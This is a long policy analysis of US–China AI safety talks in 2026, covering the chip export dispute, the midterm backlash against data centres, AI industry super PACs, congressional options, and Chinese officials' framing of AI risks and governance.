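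Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, has said there is no evidence that it exported chips illegally.

Bessent was leading the AI talks with China while demanding tighter controls on its access to chips. Lutnick had reportedly resisted tighter limits but was not known as an advocate of safety talks. The cabinet members who wanted to discuss AI risks with China were therefore not the same ones who wanted to sell it more chips. Bessent's toughness on chips may have helped him defend the talks at home.

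The quarrel could still damage the talks. CAISI, the government's centre for testing frontier models, belongs to the Commerce Department. If Bessent wants to exchange testing methods with China, he will need specialists from the department he publicly criticised. After the Shenzhen meeting, he played down the disagreement and said all officials were following Trump's instructions.

Congress put much more visible pressure on the administration over chips than over AI talks. According to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*, two senior Democrats demanded that Lutnick preserve records of decisions on Nvidia's exports, Republican committee chairmen asked Huang and a Commerce official to appear before them, and Lutnick reportedly agreed to testify to a Senate committee on 10 December. This pressure narrows what Trump could offer Xi, because any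 deal trading safety commitments for chip access would now face hostile questions from both parties.

Trump nonetheless kept some flexibility. His government already allowed China to buy Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, under licence, though Bessent said China had ordered few. Trump also suggested that China might get Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best available. When reporters asked him on 16 November how hard to press Beijing, he said it was unwise to "insult China just before you get there".

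### Why "super intelligence"?

The administration had begun calling AI "super intelligence", or SI, before the September summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said Xi had agreed to use the term too, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account still used "AI". Each government could therefore publish the agreement using the term it preferred for its domestic audience.

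No official has fully explained in public the choice of the term "super intelligence", but it suits Trump's politics. It sounds like something a country would want to win, and Trump told the APEC summit that Americans had to both watch the technology and "cherish it". The new name also allowed him to discuss the dangers of AI without appearing to adopt his predecessor's programme.

The label also makes it unclear what the two governments are discussing. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, which Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning in his Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The administration's usage also covers ordinary chatbots and military software, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" may never cover superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

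### Weighing the explanations

New capabilities best explain why the talks started. The administration had ignored China on AI for more than a year, and officials reopened the question within weeks of Mythos. But new capabilities do not explain the pace of the talks. If fear of AI had driven events throughout, the Hugging Face breach should have led to an urgent meeting in July or August. The breach may instead have strengthened the case for including an incident channel in the September agreement, and experts did cite it as an example of what such a channel should cover.

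Pressure from voters and insiders does not explain the May agreement. Polls had shown support for AI rules throughout 2025, when Trump did nothing about talks, and Amodei's essay appeared four months after the Beijing summit. The essay could have influenced the September agreement, which came about two weeks later. However, Bessent's negotiators were discussing an idea that the White House had favoured since May, and Trump publicly dismissed the critics' fears during those two weeks. The Republicans lost seats in the November midterm elections after the dialogue and channel were settled, though the losses may have affected how Trump talked about safety afterwards. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai told Global Times that the elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

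Trump's wish for a stable trade relationship explains much that the capability shock does not. Trade negotiators held the first AI dialogue, the same officials prepared the next one, and the talks advanced when the two leaders were due to meet. A modest AI agreement gave the leaders another result to announce at each summit. It also gave both governments a reason to keep the chip dispute from damaging the rest of the relationship. But trade alone cannot explain the AI talks, because the two countries negotiated over tariffs throughout 2025 without opening any.

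The Treasury's role partly addresses the Asia Society's complaint that nobody with authority had managed the Biden-era channel. The president listens to Bessent, who is in regular contact with his Chinese counterpart. But the Treasury does not test frontier models, and trade officials may settle for an AI text that keeps negotiations pleasant without dealing with the technical questions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they enable officials to handle disputes without the presidents.

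Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, says Trump's confidence that America is ahead in AI "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. Consistent with this, Trump told reporters in November that America was leading "by a lot" while describing his agreement with Xi. A leader who thought his country was behind might see any talk of restraint as a trap, which is how Sullivan described China's reaction to American proposals.

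Trump's confidence that the United States will win explains why he permitted talks better than it explains why he wanted them. A president who is sure of winning has little to fear from an incident channel, but little reason to accept limits that would protect the other side. Chan himself thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump's confidence also may not last. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and a Chinese model as surprising as DeepSeek's R1 could quickly reduce Trump's leeway.

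The next few months may help distinguish between these explanations. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses and the AI dialogue stops with it, the talks will have depended mainly on trade. If officials keep the incident channel working through a trade dispute, fear of the technology probably matters more to both governments than their summit diplomacy has suggested.

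## The 2026 US midterm elections: did voters' anger about AI reach the talks?

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of the US Congress after many of them campaigned against AI data centres. In local contests, voters sided against the data-centre industry almost everywhere. They complained mainly about power bills, water, noise and rich companies, and the AI talks with China do not cover these issues. By early December there was no sign that the election had changed American policy on the talks, though the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

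### How much AI mattered to voters

Two figures from NBC News's exit poll circulated after the election, 56 percent and 23 percent, and both are right. The first is the share of voters who called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, as IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports. The second is the share who chose "crucial"; another 33 percent chose "major", according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

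The poll most likely asked about data centres, not AI in general. Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both use the phrase "AI data centers". The research firm SSRS ran the exit polls for a group of media companies that included the major television networks, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*, so NBC and CBS were probably reporting the same question. A voter who worried about noise from a data centre but had no opinion on frontier AI could have answered "crucial".

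Voters could also call any number of issues crucial or major. Nearly nine in ten described the cost of living that way, and CBS News (2026) found about the same share for government corruption. Compared with those shares, 56 percent is not especially high.

Polls that asked people to pick one issue produced much lower figures. Reason reports that in an October NBC poll, 3 percent named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their votes, and AI came last, with 1 percent. But Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Many people apparently want AI companies regulated but didn't vote for that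 reason.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the low figures are misleading too. Hardly anyone would have named data centres in 2024, and some people who put prices first were probably thinking of their electricity bills. This is a fair reason not to read too much into the 3 percent. But if concern about data centres is partly a complaint about prices, it gives a president little reason to negotiate with Beijing about frontier models.

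### The backlash against data centres

Opposition to data centres rose from 49 percent in Annenberg's poll early in the year to 61 percent in the summer, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. IBTimes Australia reports that the advertising tracker AdImpact counted $173 million of general-election advertising about data centres, almost all of it negative. Democrats who took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

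Voters also decided 41 local contests about data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, and the industry's opponents won 40. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped get them built. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of data centres and other developments. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* notes that trackers disagree about the totals and that the measures ranged from outright bans to advisory votes, so only some of them will stop construction.

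Some politicians changed their positions before the election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who said it was a pause "in name only". Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had also become more sceptical, and won. In Washington, Republicans proposed a Ratepayer Protection Act to keep the cost of new power lines off household bills, but it did not pass. The White House asked companies, utilities and governors to sign a pledge with a similar purpose.

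These moves are better evidence of electoral pressure than the exit polls are, because they show officials adjusting policy to what they expected voters to do. All of them concerned local building or electricity prices.

### The AI industry's own campaign

The AI industry spent heavily on both sides of the argument about regulation. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First (not the consultancy of the same name, which has polled on AI). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports their results, and *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) describes their donors.

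| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation under one national standard | Stronger safeguards |
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

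An independent tracker, Tech Influence Watch, counted only $79 million in spending by AI super PACs. Its total covers House and Senate seats, so it probably leaves out some spending that the networks include in their totals, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

Leading the Future won a larger share of its races mainly because it chose easier ones. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Many of its candidates had little record on AI, and not all will support its agenda. Byron Donalds, whom it helped elect governor of Florida, endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

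The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters in that district could reject Bores without rejecting the policy. Leading the Future also lost support because of its victory. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million.

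The industry's largest expenditure in a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1 to 46.7 percent in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

All this spending concerned domestic law, mainly whether Congress should override the states and how strictly it should regulate developers. Coverage of the two networks mentions no spending for or against talks with China. Anthropic's head had called for global cooperation in September, but the network he helped fund chose its candidates for their views on domestic regulation.

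### Did AI decide the result?

The strongest-looking evidence that it did comes from Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The magazine had rated every member of Congress on a scale from "AI Skeptic" to "AI Booster". It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost, or 87 percent, were boosters, along with two of the five defeated Republican senators. (Newsweek gives the Senate figure as 60 percent, which is correct only if Graham counts as a third because of the industry money behind her.)

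The comparison isn't informative without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If 85 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, to use an invented number, 15 picked at random would include about 13 boosters even if supporting AI had no effect on anyone's chances. Newsweek also published its count the day after the election, when some races were still undecided.

Trump's unpopularity is a simpler explanation for the Republican losses. His approval stood at 38 percent in early exit polls, on course to be the lowest for any president at a midterm election. Nearly two thirds of voters blamed him for high prices, The Standard reports. Most told pollsters that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran had been a mistake. CBS News called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Any large group of voters would have leaned Democratic in such a year,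 including the 76 percent who opposed a new data centre nearby.

Most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their area, yet they voted mostly for Republican candidates, so dislike of data centres usually did not outweigh party loyalty. It may still have swayed a few voters, which can be enough to decide a close race. Pete Maysmith, president of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, says this happened in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted over tax breaks for data centres and won.

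Reason cites an analysis posted on X which found that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising did worse than those who did not. The magazine suggests that the message stopped helping once Republicans had also turned against data centres. Candidates in difficult districts may also have been the most likely to use it. Under either explanation, the result is a poor measure of how many votes the issue was worth, and a social media post is weak evidence anyway.

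Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, called such claims "wish-casting". Investors and lobbyists have reasons, mostly unrelated to voters, to care how the elections are interpreted. The polls fit Kovacevich's view better.

### What voters objected to

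Most of voters' complaints about AI can be addressed at home. A town can refuse planning permission, a state can make data centres pay for their own power lines, and Congress can end tax breaks or limit political donations. Fears about jobs are harder to address, but a US–China incident channel would not help workers either. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, admitted that nobody yet had a robust set of policies to offer them.

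In focus groups, Cygnal's founder heard people describe data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the sites would be used to spy on them. Mamo thought voters were angry about a general loss of control over their lives, more than about "any one very specific thing". That anger could in principle extend to AI systems that escape human control. NDTV Profit reports that two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, and that a series of AI-enabled hacks that year had added to their concern.

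A few politicians made the connection. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won re-election easily, spoke of "tech titans" who "build bunkers" while they warn that their products could cause human extinction. But he was attacking the companies, and the obvious remedy is a law that restrains them.

Few candidates, if any, seem to have campaigned for cooperation with China. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, name eight Democrats who won after campaigning on data centres, AI laws or technology more broadly, but do not describe any of them as having called for a treaty or for cooperation with Beijing. A candidate may have done so unnoticed, but the issue did not feature in the main accounts of the election.

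Republicans campaigned on China by arguing that the United States had to win the AI race. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had not resonated "at all in places that it really needed to". If she is right, a president who negotiated with Xi would have less to fear from voters than the rhetoric about a race suggests. That would not show that voters wanted negotiations, since they may only have thought that a race with China was a poor reason to pay more for electricity.

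The backlash could also hinder the talks, which its supporters did not intend. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity, although some projects could move to other states. Trump's confidence that America is ahead has made it easier for him to talk to China. If local votes slowed American construction while China kept building, he might become less willing to discuss restraint, and Chinese officials might see less need to offer any.

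### What a Democratic Congress can do

*Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) reports that Democrats had won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, with some races still undecided. With those seats, they can investigate without Republican support but will need it to pass almost any legislation.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
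| Hold hearings and issue subpoenas | Committee majority | None |
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| End debate on a bill in the Senate | 60 | 6 |
| Approve a treaty in a full Senate | 67 | 13 |
| Override a presidential veto | 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House | 13 senators and 31 representatives |

Hearings will probably come first. Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would have to plant forests to supply the paper for all the subpoenas. Committees could also summon the officials who run the talks with China and ask what counts as an incident, or what the two presidents agreed about military AI. The administration has published little on either question, so even a few clear answers would let outsiders judge the talks. But Chinese officials would hear the answers too, and might say less in private if they expected Congress to make their remarks public.

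Congress also controls funding. It can give more money to CAISI, the government's testing centre, so that its specialists can support the talks, or it can forbid spending on cooperation. Since 2011 it has used budget laws to bar NASA from most direct work with China, and it could restrict the AI dialogue in the same way. Trump would find such a restriction harder to veto in a large spending bill than in a separate bill, because he would have to reject all the other spending too.

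Democrats and Republicans are most likely to act together on export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced two hearings in early December about the risk that powerful chips had reached China. Senator Elizabeth Warren said afterwards that Congress had "an obligation to pass laws", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A law that fixed the limits on chip sales would stop Trump from relaxing them as part of a bargain with Xi. The United States would have less to offer, but the law might also reassure hawks that China will not use the safety talks to get better chips.

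The most drastic proposals have the least chance of passing. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that he has proposed a 20-year prison sentence for anyone who develops superintelligence. He has also proposed 50 percent public ownership of American AI companies. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a superintelligence ban and a pause in advanced AI development.

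A ban could help American negotiators, who could tell Beijing that the United States had already accepted the limit they were asking China to accept. But it would also give away something they might have traded for a Chinese promise, and critics would say that China could now build superintelligence first. A law that took effect only when China adopted a similar ban would answer that objection, provided that inspectors could check compliance. None of this is likely to matter before 2029, because Trump would almost certainly veto a ban.

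Congress could do more for the talks with a modest law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents to the government, since the incident channel needs those reports to work. Such a law would still need the votes of six Republican senators. A few Republicans might be interested. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. His network has to persuade far fewer people than its opponents do.

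The change of majority may also matter less for frontier AI than for data centres. In Newsweek's ratings, the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress differed clearly on data centres but held similar views on AI safety, regulation and national security. A new majority will therefore not necessarily want an agreement with China.

### What politicians have said about Beijing

Senate Democrats had addressed the talks before the election. In September, shortly before Xi visited Washington, Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards for frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. *Politico* (2026), from the Greek outlet Enikos, reports that the senators also raised a mutual slowdown or temporary pause in developing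 advanced systems. Their proposals went well beyond the dialogue and incident channel that Trump announced days later.

The letter shows that some Democrats wanted more ambitious talks, but 17 senators are only a quarter of the number needed to approve a treaty. Other Democrats were more concerned that Trump would concede too much. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a news conference that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate minority leader, held that week with Warren and Andy Kim to press Trump over his dealings with Xi. A senator can want both strict chip controls and a safety agreement, but any president who sought both would have to get Beijing to accept the agreement while enforcing the controls.

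Since the vote, Democrats have talked mostly about domestic action. Ted Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, promised hearings on AI and votes on "reasonable" guardrails, according to Gândul's *Democrații iau în considerare să limiteze dezvoltarea accelerată a superinteligenței*. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted the new House majority to protect jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". Neither party's leaders appear to have commented prominently on the AI talks with Beijing in the month after the election. Republicans had little reason to comment, since criticising the talks would have meant criticising Trump, and praising them would have drawn attention to dangers he plays down.

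### No effect, or too early to tell?

Sixteen days after the election, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, a position he had also taken at the United Nations in September. His government had agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel before anyone voted. The election therefore changed neither his stated position nor those agreements. The one possible sign of a shift is that he spoke of "moderate regulations" after an hour-long meeting with Xi, but he may have said this because Xi wanted to hear it.

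Sixteen days is a short time to look for an effect. Democrats did not yet chair any committees and could not compel anyone to testify. After the nuclear freeze campaign won referendums in 1982, a year passed before Reagan suggested to his secretary of state that he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons. If Congress investigates AI companies for two years, it could find evidence that alarms the public more than anything in the campaign did.

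But politicians do not have to wait for an election result to respond to voters. Abbott stopped issuing permits months before he lost his job, and the White House wanted its electricity pledge signed before the vote. If candidates had believed that voters wanted an agreement with China, some would probably have campaigned on one in the autumn. Their silence suggests that voters were not demanding one, and more time will not change that as long as people are mainly angry about electricity bills. Trump also cannot run for president again, so he has less to lose than Republicans who will face the voters in 2028.

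The election is more likely to affect the talks through the people it sent to Congress. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the country's most far-reaching state AI laws, both won House seats with help from Public First. They know more about regulating AI developers than most of their new colleagues do, and they can take up issues beyond the ones that brought their voters to the polls.

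## China: talks in a state without competitive elections

China's leaders face no competitive national elections, but their worries about the Communist Party's hold on power still affect what they want from AI safety talks. They fear that enemies will use AI against the party, and they need the growth that AI could bring. These concerns help explain which dangers China raises, but its decisions about when to talk have depended more on its bargaining with Washington, especially over chips.

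### What takes the place of elections

Every five years, delegates to a party congress elect a Central Committee, which formally chooses the party's top leaders. In practice, senior figures settle the important appointments beforehand, so Xi Jinping depends much more on other senior officials, the armed forces and the security services than on majority opinion.

Public unrest could still weaken a leader's standing with those groups. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and the government abandoned most of its restrictions within weeks. The virus was also spreading too fast for the restrictions to work, so the protests were probably only part of the reason. China has not had protests on that scale about AI.

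China's legislature formally ratifies important treaties, but it does not reject what the party leadership has approved. Xi therefore has what Putnam calls a large win-set, meaning a wide range of agreements he could get ratified at home. But his officials can promise little until he decides he wants an agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in October 2026 that even a limited dialogue matters because it shows a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Since hardly anyone could stop Xi from accepting a deal, the main domestic question is what would make him want one.

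### Fear for the party's rule

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on the dangers of AI on 13 September 2026, eleven days before Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* called it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses those dangers. The Los Angeles Times reported that Chen had warned that "runaway AI capabilities" could threaten party control. A US official told the newspaper that the article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government.

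Chen's own list is less dramatic. The Chinese financial website JRJ published his descriptions of six risks.

| Risk | Chen's examples | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes and automated accounts that spread political rumours | "Hostile forces" |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Some foreign states and organisations |
| Espionage and leaks | Chinese users who put sensitive data into foreign AI products | Foreign spies and careless users |
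| Unequal development | Trade blacklists, technology controls and closed models | "Certain countries" |
| Social order | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility | The technology, and laws that lag behind it |
| Warfare | The use of AI in the conflict between the US, Israel and Iran | Armies with better algorithms |

In the first row, the threat to the party comes from people who use AI to turn the public against it. None of the six risks is loss of control. The closest is the fifth, which covers bias, misuse of personal data and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for an automated decision. So the Los Angeles Times made Chen sound more like an American AI safety campaigner than he was.

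Chen's remedies are mostly domestic too. UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅* reports that the first was the party's "comprehensive leadership", including its control of the internet and of data, and the last was international cooperation. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen also wanted a platform to monitor AI risks, stronger security reviews and faster legislation. Neither account lists a limit on how capable Chinese models may become or a promise to warn other governments about accidents, though a minister's article could not have bound China to either.

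The article also presents AI as an opportunity that China must seize. In *2026*, an English translation by Cowhig (2026), Chen calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and says innovation should be "the primary driving force", with security as a baseline requirement.

Xi had come closer to discussing loss of control in July, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Full text* (Xi, 2026), the official English version of the speech, he asks how people should "get along with thinking machines". He said AI must always remain under human control. The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) reports that he wanted risk assessments, early warnings and emergency procedures, and compared AI to a powerful horse that needs a rider. Chan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi had named technological loss of control as a risk, and that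 the issue was appearing more often in official speeches and documents.

Xi's most specific pledges were about training and weather warnings rather than human control of AI. According to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026), China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years and give 30 countries access to a weather warning system. In the part of the speech that dealt with human control, Xi also urged countries to oppose "overstretching" the idea of national security, a complaint Beijing makes about American export controls.

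Xi's phrase for the AI he wants, "secure and controllable", is also ambiguous. Chinese banking regulators used it in 2014 for the computer equipment that banks should buy, and foreign companies complained that it favoured domestic suppliers. A model can be "controllable" because it obeys its operators, because the party can supervise it, or because no foreign government can cut off the chips it runs on. People's Daily, the party's newspaper, was still using the phrase on 1 December, and its meaning had become no more precise after two meetings with Trump since the speech.

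Daniel Remler, the former American negotiator, accepts that the party would dislike an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule. But he told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would see such an AI as an international problem needing a negotiated solution, particularly if it thought it was negotiating from behind.

Chen's article supports Remler. The party can censor deepfakes, forbid officials to use foreign chatbots and order Chinese companies to submit their models for review, all without Washington's help. Dima (2026) reports in *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* that Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks Beijing approaches AI safety in an adversarial way.

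Remler's argument is weaker when the dangerous system is foreign. Tighter control of Chinese companies would not keep escaped American AI agents out of Chinese power stations. The party therefore has a selfish reason to want an incident channel, but not much reason to accept limits on its own models. The September agreement covered only talks and a channel.

Chan and Remler also disagree about how China's position in the race affects its willingness to negotiate. Chan told the Los Angeles Times that China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind, whereas Remler thinks a government at a disadvantage has less reason to negotiate. The coming year may test these views, because the gap may be closing. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 percent on benchmarks after DeepSeek's September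 release, down from 15 percent earlier in 2026. Benchmarks can exaggerate how close two models are, but if Chinese leaders believe such figures, Chan's reasoning implies they will become less interested in a deal.

### Growth and jobs

The party has long justified its rule partly by pointing to rising living standards, and it now expects AI to help raise them. Its "AI Plus" programme aims to spread AI through factories, farms, hospitals, schools and government offices. The Nation Thailand reports that China's AI industries were worth more than a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in 2025 and that forecasters expected them to grow by over 30 percent in 2026.

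In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the party's senior decision-making body, to rely on China's own technology and put practical applications first, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). An international limit on training very large models might hinder this strategy relatively little, at least at first, because factories can use smaller models and Chinese companies are not the biggest spenders on frontier AI. A limit on using AI in the economy would be far harder for Beijing to accept, as would any restriction on the chips that AI needs.

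Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that China sees "multiple races", and that the American pursuit of human-level AI is only one of them. This view helps Chinese diplomats argue that the United States is creating the most serious dangers and should exercise most of the restraint. But Chinese officials also have a diplomatic reason to sound uninterested in frontier AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment points out that many people in Washington suspect a secret Chinese programme.

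Jobs are a more awkward subject for the party than growth. In June 2023 China's official unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3 percent. The statistics office then stopped publishing the figure for several months and brought it back with students excluded. AI could make the problem worse by replacing junior office workers. The AI Plus plan mentions employment, but Chen's six risks do not include unemployment, even though it would be an obvious source of discontent.

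Fear of unemployment gives China little reason to negotiate with the United States, just as American voters' fears about jobs give the US government little reason to negotiate with China. The Chinese government can slow the adoption of AI in particular industries, retrain workers or pay companies to keep them without an international agreement. The party's need for economic growth has probably influenced the talks more, since it gives China a reason to seek access to chips and resist limits on AI.

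### Ministries and agencies

At least five parts of the Chinese government have a stake in AI safety. The Cyberspace Administration regulates online content and AI services, and the industry ministry promotes the companies that build them. The Ministry of State Security looks for spies and political threats, the foreign ministry handles diplomacy, and the commerce ministry ran the trade consultations where the first AI dialogue of 2026 took place.

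They describe the dangers slightly differently. On 1 September, twelve days before Chen's article appeared, a Cyberspace Administration official presented a list of five AI risks. Jiemian's report on her briefing, *中央网信办* (2026), lists "loss of control" among its keywords. In July the industry ministry announced that it had found security risks in some versions of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. A ministry that identifies a new danger can usually ask for more staff and powers to deal with it.

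This is weak evidence of rivalry, however. Chen published his article in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine, which looks more like cooperation. His call for better coordination between departments might mean that he thought coordination was poor, that he wanted a larger role for his ministry, or just that he was repeating a stock phrase that Chinese officials use about most subjects. Outsiders rarely learn which department objected to what.

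The choice of ministry could still affect the talks. Commerce officials are used to bargaining over tariffs and export controls, so AI safety may become one item in a larger deal. Security officials know more about the technical side of cyberattacks but would hesitate to tell Americans how an accident happened, because the explanation might reveal weaknesses in Chinese systems. Chan has suggested that the two countries begin with "selective sharing" based partly on public information about incidents, which would reduce that risk.

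Information may also never reach the ministries. In the winter of 2002–03, Chinese officials concealed the spread of SARS, and in April 2003 the party dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. A provincial official whose local AI company had caused a serious accident would have similar reasons to hide it, and the central government could not then warn the United States.

### The appeal of leading an international coalition

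China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and a day after the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips. The initiative is a statement of principles that calls for safe, reliable and controllable AI, and for governments to cooperate against misuse by terrorists and criminals. The Chinese text published by the security website 安全内参 also states that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size, strength or social system.

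One clause opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion, spread false information or interfere in another country's "social system" and "social order". This reflects the party's fear for its own rule. The first risk Chen named three years later was much the same. International rules that treated foreign political messages as an attack on sovereignty would support the party's censorship at home, and some other authoritarian governments would welcome such rules too.

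Xi promoted the idea of a global AI body at the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use*). In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua. That is about as many countries as attended Britain's summit at Bletchley. But the agreement does not require its signatories to stop building anything, and Xinhua's article is mostly about access to AI and help for poorer countries.

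These initiatives let China present itself as the generous power. "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country," Xi said in Shanghai, calling instead for "a symphony of international cooperation". He was alluding to the United States, whose officials had been rejecting global governance of AI for more than a year. China can supply training and affordable models, which many developing countries want more than rules on frontier AI. Those countries' support also helps Beijing at the United Nations.

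State media give domestic audiences the same account. In a November 2026 article, Xinhua described Cambodian prawn farmers whose yearly income rose from about $1,000 to over $3,000 a hectare after they used a Chinese "smart farm" system. Xinhua also said that people around the world had downloaded Chinese open-source AI models more than 10 billion times. Chinese academics contribute to this account too. Liu and Xu (2025), writing in a university journal, describe global AI safety governance as stuck and offer a "Chinese solution".

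This resembles how India's government presented the New Delhi declaration to Indians. In both countries, the publicity shows what the government wanted people to believe, but nobody has shown that it made people more satisfied with their leaders. The benefits abroad would probably have justified China's initiatives even if no Chinese newspaper had covered them.

### Nationalism and the price of backing down

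Fearon expected democracies to signal their intentions better than autocracies because voters can punish a leader who backs down. The political scientist Jessica Weeks challenged this in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). She argues that most unelected leaders need the support of powerful insiders who can remove them. These insiders can impose audience costs too, if they can act together, if they dislike the retreat, and if foreign governments can see that the leader is at risk.

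Weeks tested this on military disputes since the Second World War by checking whether the target of a threat responded with force or threats of its own. A target that resists presumably doubts that the other side is serious. She found that democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies. Threats were less effective when they came from regimes dominated by one person, where insiders owe their careers and safety to the leader and find it dangerous to organise against him.

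China is hard to place in this scheme. For decades it had the kind of collective party leadership that can punish a leader. Xi has since removed the limit on presidential terms, taken a third term as party leader and filled the top posts with allies. If insiders can no longer punish him, Weeks's theory implies that his public commitments should be less credible abroad. Her evidence is about threats of force, though, and breaking a promise to share information about AI may anger different people than a military retreat would.

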